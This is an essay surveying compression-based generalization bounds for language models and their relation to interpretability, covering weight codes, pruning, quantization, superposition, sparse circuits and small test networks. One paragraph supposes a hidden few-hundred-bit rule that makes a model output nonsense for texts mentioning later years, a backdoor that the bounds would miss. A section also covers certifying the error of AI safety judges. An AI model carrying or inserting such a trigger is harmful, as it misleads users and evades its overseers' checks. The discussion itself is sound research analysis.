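A code for weights gives different codewords to models that behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input in a stated collection. An implementation here includes the weights and the rules for rounding intermediate results, among them the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens. If implementation e has prior probability ν(e), the complexity of a behavior g is

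K(g) = ln(1 / Σ ν(e)),

where the sum runs over all implementations that produce g. This complexity replaces L(h) ln 2 in the KL form of the Occam bound.

One small test covered all 512 matrices of nine binary weights, each run with intermediate results rounded to either 4 or 8 bits. Naming one of these 1,024 implementations takes 10 bits. Three of them made the same predictions on all 125 possible inputs, so naming their shared behavior takes log₂(1,024/3) = 8.4 bits.

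They also certified six complete language models with four layers each. Counting equivalent implementations together saved 1,400 to 3,200 bits and lowered the bounds by about 2 to 5% compared with a code for the compressed weights. In the best case, the bound fell from 0.6285 to 0.5985 bits per token. The examples were drawn at random from a fixed, finite list of text passages, so the guarantee applies to the average over that list, which could also be computed directly by running the model on every passage.

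Listing all implementations is impossible for larger models. Eamaz and Soltanalian instead look for output-layer weights whose sign flips, even combined, are too small to change any prediction on the inputs they check. They find 27,550 such weights in OLMoE-1B-7B and test them on 8,192 new passages. With 98.33% confidence, the chance that any allowed combination of sign flips changes a required prediction on a new passage is at most 0.22% or 0.26%, depending on how the cache is rounded.

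This is useful for editing or pruning a model safely, but it limits only disagreement with the unedited model, not the model's loss. The saving of 27,550 bits would also hardly affect a compression bound, because the 7 billion weights of such a model take 28 billion bits at 4 bits each, about a million times as many.

### What a next-token guarantee covers

The document-level bound limits the average loss on new documents from the same source. The token-level bounds, including those of Finzi and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, limit the average loss when only the next token is redrawn in each context of the training text, so they don't cover new contexts.

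The difficulty of predicting the redrawn token depends on the context. In the middle of a famous quotation, only one continuation is likely, so a model that has memorized the quotation will also predict the redrawn token. At the start of a sentence, many tokens are possible, and memorizing the one that occurred does not help. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how varied the next tokens are and found that many contexts have many possible continuations. A model therefore can't achieve a low bound by memorization alone.

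They also estimated the average loss on redrawn tokens for several sizes of GPT-2, and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak evidence of a specific link between the two, because almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate strongly across so few models.

Familiar contexts matter most in some applications. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence of amino acids and use a model to suggest changes. A model with 94 million parameters trained on such sequences had a bound of 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

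These guarantees do little to constrain a model's behavior on text unlike its training data. Suppose someone adds a rule that makes the model produce nonsense whenever a text mentions a year later than its training data. The rule might take a few hundred bits to describe and would hardly affect the training loss, so every bound above would stay practically the same. The document-level bound would not reveal the problem either, because it covers only documents from the same source, which rarely mention those years.

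Low next-token loss doesn't imply truthfulness. If the training text repeats a false claim, a model lowers its loss by predicting it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to whole texts that the model writes, because the model then continues from its own words, and the training text may not contain those contexts. Even for existing text, a small gap per token adds up. At 0.26 nats per character, the bound allows a difference of 260 nats over 1,000 characters, which is a factor of e^260 in the probability of the whole passage. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the difference in quality between generated and natural text may be more relevant, but their theorem doesn't do this.

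### Certifying a judge's decisions

Some language models act as judges that decide whether another model's answer is safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of these decisions instead of the loss on next tokens. This avoids the obstacles that language modeling presents. The examples are prompt-response pairs, which can be drawn independently, and the error on each decision is 0 or 1. The description covers only a small adjustment to an existing judge, because the decoder already has the rest of the model.

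Lamb and colleagues' shortest adjustments have one number per layer. Fixed matrices expand this number into changes to all the layer's weights. In Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, 32 such numbers at 2 bits each take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scaling factor for each layer would add 512 bits, so their method, LoRA-GT, uses one factor for the whole model, which cuts the description from 576 bits to 80. With 792 training examples and a training error of 10%, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a judge with an 80-bit description has an error of at most about 27%.

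The experiments covered five judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four collections of 792 to 300,567 labeled examples. For each judge on each collection, they gave certified bounds on the error rate and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label. In all 40 cases, LoRA-GT had the lowest bound and ordinary LoRA adjustments gave vacuous bounds.

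On the largest collection, BeaverTails, the upper bound on LoRA-GT's error rate was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge. Its measured test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary LoRA, whose adjustments took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best average bounds for the two smallest collections. For the two largest, 4 bits gave better bounds, because with so many examples the shorter description lowered the bound less than the extra rounding errors raised it.

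The bound depended much more on the length of the adjustment than on the size of the judge, as expected when the judge is part of the decoder. For the same reason, the guarantee would fail if the original judge had been trained on the certification examples.

The method can use every labeled example for both training and certification, without holding out a test set, which helps when labels are scarce. The certificate holds only while the prompts and the model being judged stay the same. A new system prompt or a change in how that model generates answers can alter the distribution of responses, and the bound must then be recomputed with new examples.

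## Why a short weight code need not be readable

A person could read all 80 bits that adjust a safety judge, or all 389 bytes that describe an MNIST classifier, and learn nothing about how either model decides. A weight code only has to let an agreed decoder rebuild the network, while an explanation has to let a reader with limited computation predict the network's behavior, verify a claim about it, or change it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, likewise want explanations that help people monitor, predict and steer AI systems. The explanation length is the number of bits needed to state such an explanation.

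| | Weight code | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | An agreed decoder | A reader with limited computation |
| Purpose | To rebuild the network | To predict, verify or alter its behavior |
| Work left for the receiver | No limit | Must be within the reader's means |
| Left out of the length | Whatever the decoder contains | Whatever the reader already knows |

Lotfi and colleagues point out that only the size of the compressed model matters for their generalization bounds, so they can use compression methods that would require too much computation in practice. The Occam bound holds however long decoding takes.

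### A classifier in 389 bytes

The 389 bytes hold a short list of numbers that a fixed random matrix expands into all the MNIST classifier's weights. Together with a random seed, they determine the whole network, but none of the numbers stands for a stroke, a loop or a step in the calculation. If two such numbers expanded into three weights, for example, raising the first number by 1 might change the weights by 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, only because the random-number generator produced those values. With another seed, the same 389 bytes would give different weights and almost certainly a network that can't read digits. An engineer who wanted the classifier to stop confusing 4s with 9s would not know which number to change, because each one shifts nearly all the weights.

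Decoding the 389 bytes produces an ordinary LeNet-5, which is no easier to understand than one trained in the usual way. Classifying a single image takes several hundred thousand multiplications, or days of work for a person who does one per second. A computer needs only a moment, but many questions concern more than one image, such as whether changing a single pixel can ever alter the classification. With 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, too many to run the network on, and the 389 bytes provide no other way to settle the question.

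The requential code of Qiu and colleagues is even less informative to read, because it is only a list of batch numbers. To produce the batch for an entry such as 48,213, the decoder needs the student exactly as it was at that step. A reader therefore cannot tell which text the entry refers to without first repeating all the earlier training.

### Short programs with costly consequences

A short code can be hard to use because its consequences can take a long time to work out. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its previous color if exactly two of its four nearest neighbors are black, and otherwise returns to its previous color. From a simple starting row, this rule produces a pattern of growing size and complexity.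 The rule and the starting row fully determine the thousandth row, but a reader who knows both has no obvious way to find it except by running the automaton.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of this work. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. In other words, any fast way of producing the string needs at least s bits that a slower way could do without. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, compares several kinds of string:

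| String | Shortest known program | Running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Short | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Short | Shallow |
| The second million digits of pi | Very short | Longer | Possibly deep |

The program for pi computes two million digits and throws away the first million. Nobody has proven that its output is deep, because a short, fast program might also produce it. Depth also differs from age, since old rocks are not deep if a computer can quickly simulate their long, uneventful history.

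A language model with a requential code may be deep. At about 1 bit per parameter, the code for a model with a billion parameters has a billion bits, but running it means repeating the training. A file that stores the same weights at 16 bits each loads quickly but is 15 billion bits longer. The model is deep only if no other program is both nearly as short as the code and nearly as fast as the file. The MNIST classifier is not very deep, because its 389 bytes are already a fast program for the weights, so the difficulty of understanding it must have other causes.

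Finding a short program can also be much harder than running it. If a cipher works like the pseudorandom generator described earlier and its seed is a 128-bit key, finding the key might take up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) guesses. Complexity theorists widely believe that generators this strong exist, but they haven't proved it. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is hard to find a nearly shortest program for it from the object itself. Trained weights could be cryptic too, so failing to find a short account of a network doesn't show that none exists.

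### What an efficient code leaves out

Readers rely on redundancy, such as headings, repeated terms and familiar word order. It takes up space, but it lets them start in the middle, notice a misprint and check one statement against another. A compressor removes this redundancy by cutting whatever the rest of the message already implies. The shortest program for an object can't be compressed by more than a few bits, or there would be a shorter program, so its digits look random.

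In the earlier four-codeword example, A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111, so the message ABCA is 0101100. If the first digit flips, the receiver reads 1101100 as CCA, with a single C in place of AB. With two digits for every symbol, the message would be one digit longer, but the same error would change only the first symbol. Arithmetic coding turns the MNIST classifier's whole list of numbers into one fraction, so no number has bits of its own, and a reader can't pick out the last one without decoding those before it.

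The extreme case is Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, which *Epistemology as Information Theory* (Chaitin, 2005) defines as the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses eventually halts. The first N binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to N bits halt. To decide this, one runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−K) to a total whenever a K-bit program halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those N digits, any program of up to N bits that is still running will run forever, because its halting would push the total above Ω. Thirty digits can therefore replace a table with an entry for each of the roughly two billion strings of up to 30 digits. Looking up an entry in the table is fast, but the time the total takes to reach the N-digit number grows faster than any computable function of N.

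### Decoders that mean nothing to the reader

A code can also be short because the decoder already contains most of the information. At a conference where Bennett presented logical depth, Andreas Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that a computer with the genome built in could not fairly count as simple. Studying the letter "H" would teach a reader nothing about the genome, because the genome is stored in the computer.

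*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an update of 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, that brings a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The 13 numbers don't explain how the model solves the problems, because the method is encoded in the other 8 billion. Those are already in the decoder, where they take 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, about 600 million times as many as the update. The paper used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, so the length of an update depends on the training method as well as on what the model can do afterwards.

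The MNIST decoder contains random numbers instead of a trained network. These numbers have nothing to do with handwritten digits, and the reader can't interpret them either.

Whether an explanation is short also depends on the decoder, which here is the reader. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a version of information theory in which the receiver can draw logical conclusions, so the sender can leave out whatever the receiver can deduce. Similarly, "it looks for a closed loop" is a short explanation for a reader who knows what a loop is and can tell that an 8 has two. Translating the 389 bytes into such terms would require separate research, and the translation could be much longer than the bytes.

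### Four combinations of code and explanation

A code and an explanation can each be short or long, and all four combinations are possible:

| Weight code | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | A network that computes parity |
| Short | Long | A network that gives the second million digits of pi |
| Long | Short | A network that has memorized random labels |
| Long | Long | A network that plays Go or models language |

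The hand-compiled parity network described earlier takes about 870 bits and works by switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This short explanation lets a reader predict the answer for any sequence and see how to reverse all the answers. Researchers have also found short explanations for trained networks. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge the relative depth of objects from the slightly different images in the two eyes. By tracing the connection weights, they found that the network mainly uses negative weights to suppress false matches between the images, rather than positive weights to find true ones. This explanation describes the network's strategy but would not predict every answer.

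Suppose a network takes a position from 1,000,001 to 2,000,000 and returns the digit of pi at that position. A short program can describe its behavior, but a reader who can't carry out the long calculation needs a table of a million digits, or 3.3 million bits, unless someone finds a quicker method. The MNIST classifier also seems to have a short code and a long explanation, but this is less certain because nobody has proved that it has no short explanation.

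The network that memorized random labels for 50,000 images takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe. It can still be explained in one sentence: the network stores an arbitrary label for each training image. From this, a reader can infer that it will be right on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. The sentence doesn't give the individual labels, and an account that did would also need about 166,000 bits. That account could still be easy to use, because it would be a table where the reader can look up and check each label separately.

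If a reader can work out a network's output for every input from an explanation, the explanation is itself a code for the network's behavior, with the reader as decoder. A complete explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest code for that behavior. An explanation can be much shorter only if it answers coarser questions than what the network outputs for a given input. But the shortest code need not be a usable explanation, because decoding it may require more computation than a reader can do.

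For networks trained on Go or natural language, no one knows of a short code or a short explanation. The known codes may be long partly because current compressors are poor and partly because what the networks have learned about is itself complex.

### A recipe is not an account of the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that programmers can define an image classifier in fewer than 100 lines of code. Students can learn how its architecture, learning rule and loss work. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect each one, but they can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

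*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already pointed out that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the behavior of every unit, the learning rule and every training example, yet it is still unclear what it would mean to understand the network.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short account exists for networks that perform complicated tasks as well as people do. They contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough never to lose despite 255,168 possible games, with Go, for which no comparably short set of rules is known. They put the number of reasonably probable Go games at 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a rule that excludes half of them still leaves 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Any small set of rules would therefore leave out much useful information.

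The number of games is weak evidence, though, because Nim, in which players take objects from piles, has a short rule for perfect play however large the piles are. The argument from ordinary knowledge is stronger. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects, each with similar facts attached, and Lillicrap and Kording infer that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world and doesn't compress.

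In terms of description length, Lillicrap and Kording's recipe is a code for the training run. A recipe of a hundred 80-character lines takes 64,000 bits, while the labels for ImageNet alone take about 12 million. The recipe is therefore compact only if the receiver already has the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and propose dividing the description into compact principles and data that nobody can summarize. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn. The genome limits the inherited part of that process to about 6 billion bits, but what a brain learns from experience has no such limit.

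They treat compactness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, so the MNIST classifier doesn't contradict them. It does show that incompressible facts are not the only obstacle to understanding. They remark that even networks for MNIST can't readily be compressed into a form that people can read. Three years later, Lotfi and colleagues compressed an MNIST network into an extremely short code, but it was no more readable.

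They also doubt that there is a useful level of description between the recipe and the weights. Temperature and pressure summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. But some networks do have such a level. The 2015 paper describes a linear network with 5,000 units, which can have up to 25 million connections. The structure of these connections confines the activity to six dimensions, and researchers can work out the dynamics in those dimensions from the network's spontaneous activity. The study of depth perception also found a middle level in a network trained on a narrow task. The balloon argument applies mainly to networks with broad knowledge of the world.

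### Understanding as compression

Chaitin defends nearly the opposite view, that "Understanding is compression!" He treats a theory as a program that calculates the facts and judges it by how much shorter it is than those facts, so the best theory is the smallest program. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who observed that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones. Likewise, there is always a program that lists the facts, but it explains nothing because it is as long as the facts themselves.

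By this standard, the MNIST classifier is a good theory of its training labels. Sending the classifier and then correcting its errors takes about 25,000 bits, an eighth of what it takes to send the labels alone. Chaitin's measure doesn't account for running time or the kind of reader, so an explanation of handwriting that people could follow would count as a worse theory if it were longer.

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. Both the representation and the decoder that unpacks it must belong to that person. His example is a fellow student who memorized an entire logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers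 a few central ideas and can reconstruct the rest.

Under this version, having the 389 bytes doesn't count as understanding. Wilkenfeld writes that people who only know which button starts a prediction program hardly understand the subject, because the program makes the predictions for them. A scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her theory, since she can predict what kind of result to expect.

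### Limiting the reader's computation

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* criticizes the classical measures of information for assuming observers with unlimited computation. Limiting computation might reconcile the two sides if an explanation is defined as a short code that the reader can use in the time available. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) discusses Chaitin's idea with a similar condition, that a scientific model should give its result sooner than the phenomenon unfolds. If the phenomenon is a trained network, a rebuilt copy fails this condition because it takes as long to run as the original.

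The limit correctly excludes programs that take too long to run, such as the short program for a reader who can't compute two million digits of pi, or the requential code for a reader who can't repeat the training. It doesn't exclude the MNIST code if the reader only has to predict one answer at a time, because any laptop can decode the bytes and run the network. It does exclude that code if the reader must also answer general questions, such as whether a single pixel can ever change the result or what would happen if someone removed a unit. With the one-sentence explanation of the parity network, a reader can answer such a question at once, because changing any single digit of the sequence reverses the answer.

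With general questions included, Lillicrap and Kording's position is largely compatible with the compression view. Both are consistent with the idea that understanding requires a compact account and that the shortest code may not provide one. But Wilkenfeld argues that people can understand a complicated world through simple representations, while Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any compact account of a broadly capable network would work.

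An account's readability depends on more than the number of computation steps, however. All of propositional logic can be written with one connective, the Sheffer stroke, where p|q means "not both p and q". "Not p" becomes p|p, and "p or q" becomes (p|p)|(q|q). A computer translates between this notation and the ordinary one almost instantly, but people find the ordinary one much easier to understand. According to Wilkenfeld, this is because most people can only memorize the Sheffer-stroke system by rote, so for them it isn't compressed. *Compressing Graphs* proposes the further requirement that the content of understanding be a compressible graph, which would keep the account short and also represent how the parts of a subject connect.

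Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and note that these measures can rank the same explanations differently. The number of bits also depends on the reader's background knowledge, which nobody can write out in full the way an experimenter can publish the source code of a decoder fixed before training.

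## What pruned, sparse and very small networks show

If shorter weight codes made networks easier for people to understand, a heavily pruned network should be more interpretable than the original. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning makes a network more interpretable, makes no difference, or makes it less interpretable by forcing it to pack its concepts more tightly.

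### Pruning a trained network

Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They measured interpretability by network dissection, which looks for units that recognize a single human concept. It uses images whose pixels people have labeled with colors, textures, objects and scenes. The method compares the pixels where a unit responds most strongly with the pixels that have a certain label. The unit counts as interpretable if the number of pixels in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, exceeds 0.05. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 400, and 40 pixels belong to both. The ratio is 40/460, or 0.087, so the unit counts as a dog detector, although 60 of the 100 pixels it responds to don't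 show a dog.

Networks pruned to 16.8% of their weights were as accurate as before. Among the 2,048 units examined, the number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they recognized had hardly changed. Storing the remaining weights at 32 bits each, plus their positions, takes about 6 bits per original weight. The pruned network's description is therefore less than a fifth as long as the original's, but the network is no more interpretable by these counts. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy and interpretability together.

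With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognized the same concept as before. Only a little over half of the originally interpretable units therefore still recognized their original concept.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, by removing single weights, whole filters, or the input channels of filters. Retraining restored most of the accuracy. One network that had lost 60% of its weights reached 72.3%, compared with 72.1% for an unpruned network with extra training.

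Von Rad and Seuffert used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which compares the images that activate a unit most and least with other images to estimate how easily an observer could predict the unit's response. The score's correlation with the share of pruned weights was only 0.092. But pruned networks that had not been retrained scored high even though their predictions were nearly random. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network that mainly distinguishes colors could have very predictable units and still misclassify almost everything. The score was low for units in the last layer, although each represents one known class. The weak correlation may therefore reflect the score's limitations as much as the effect of pruning.

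Both measures assess units one at a time. They do not test whether pruning makes it easier to trace how units work together, which is where removing connections would most likely help.

### Rounding a trained network

Quantization can change a network's internal features while barely changing its predictions. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) studies this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers then try to interpret each feature. Features that sometimes respond very strongly reliably survived quantization, while weak ones were the most vulnerable. Pruning damaged similar features. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was not a reliable indicator of the damage.

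Other measures give less uniform results. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted the neurons that contribute most to a model's predictions. Quantization increased the count in two smaller models, Phi-2 and Qwen-3B, but reduced it in Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared which parts of an image classifiers relied on before and after quantization, and concluded that the choice of architecture matters as much as the quantization strategy.

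An explanation of the original network may therefore not hold for the quantized version that people use.

### More features than neurons

Compression can also make a network harder to interpret. In many networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as the color red) than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.

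In their simplest example, a network has to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features are usually present, it keeps the two most important ones and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as directions toward the corners of a pentagon:

| Feature present | First number | Second number |
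|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The network detects a feature by computing how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the result is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves only feature 1 nonzero.

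The method fails if features 1 and 3 occur together. Their sum is the point (0.19, 0.59), which gives 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature is independently present 10% of the time, two or more occur together in only 8% of inputs. Storing three extra features can be worth these errors.

Using fewer weights makes the network harder to interpret. The first number depends on all five features and the second on four, so neither can be interpreted on its own. Five separate numbers, one for each feature, would be easy to interpret, but every unit that takes them as input would need five weights instead of two.

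The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so superposition can save much more in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks with sparse connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes a network whose neurons have mixed meanings as a compressed version of a hypothetical larger one with a neuron for each concept. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply beyond toy models. If they do apply, they would help explain why pruning a finished network helps so little, since deleting its small weights doesn't give each feature its own neuron.

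### Sparsity during training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this mixing by training language models on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, and they gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

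They then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a program, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimizer searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other individual channels) that kept the task loss at 0.15 with every other node held at its average activity. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

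At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary dense model's. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely impaired its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the main components to the rest of the model.

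A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and closes two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers had not used this behavior to find the circuit.

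They explained only three circuits this way, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Holding the other nodes at their averages is also a weaker test than replacing their activity with values from other inputs. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on the stricter test.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up on this work and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of the dense models it uses for comparison.

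Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a model of fixed size, greater sparsity also raises the loss. Gao and colleagues have not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

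They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary and acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

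### Networks that add on a circle

For a network with a narrow enough task, researchers can work out most of the method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights that had learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. It works as follows:

1. The network turns each number into angles on a circle, 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, and stores their sines and cosines. It does this for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
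2. It combines these values into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for every frequency and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

All five cosines equal 1 for the correct answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. When all five are added with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

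A weighted sum of these cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The account is not quite complete, because 79 of the 512 hidden units did not closely follow a single-frequency formula.

A reader can predict the network's answers from the rule for modular addition alone. The frequencies matter for predicting what happens when someone alters the network. Naming five of the 56 possible frequencies takes only 22 bits if the reader already knows the method.

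Nanda and colleagues also explained why this network groks. After memorization, the circular method developed gradually while accuracy on new problems stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorized solution, and accuracy on them rose sharply. Networks trained without regularization did not grok, as in the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later account in which the memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and weight decay favors the more efficient one. In this task, pressure toward smaller weights also led to a method that people can understand, because the task has a short general rule.

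### Two methods for the same sums

Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). A standard transformer added angles as described above, which they call the Clock method. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still placed the numbers on circles but used another method, which they call Pizza.

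The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12. The halfway points of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their halfway point is always the center, whether they are 1 and 7, which add up to 8, or 2 and 8, which add up to 10.

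With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to distinguish. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

For each of these circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in output scores. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Zhong and colleagues used two further tests to distinguish the methods. They checked whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as Pizza predicts, and whether the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers.

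Varying the network's width and the strength of its attention produced sharp transitions between the methods. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others used more complicated methods that did not place the numbers on circles.

### Fewer than 1,500 parameters

A small number of weights doesn't guarantee that people can understand a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization, has published a collection of tiny networks as test cases. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has studied three most closely, all of which read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest:

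| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

Under ARC's demanding standard for full understanding, an explanation must let a reader estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC then adds up, in bits, how surprising each fact in the explanation is and any surprise left in the accuracy itself. The network is fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select it.

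For the smallest network, ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and calculates the output in each. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits. Comparing two coefficients in each of four regions takes 4 more, and confirming that they are almost equal in the other two takes about 22. The total, about 40 bits, is plausibly close to what training needed. This approach doesn't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the explanation would take far more bits than the weights.

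In the 432-parameter network, ARC explained 5 of the 16 hidden units. These units track the largest number so far, or what the largest would be if one number were left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC has not worked out what they do. The errors from treating small weights as zero also build up.

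ARC then hand-designed a network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out. It is 99% accurate and much easier to understand, but it has 22 hidden units and 726 parameters. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's units to units in this design. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random lists.

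### Which kinds of compression help a reader

In weight-sparse models, having few connections per neuron seems to help someone trying to understand the network more than a short weight code does. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. The extra width helps because it spreads the same connections over more neurons. But it also makes the weight code longer, because the positions of the nonzero weights take more bits in a larger network, as they do after pruning.

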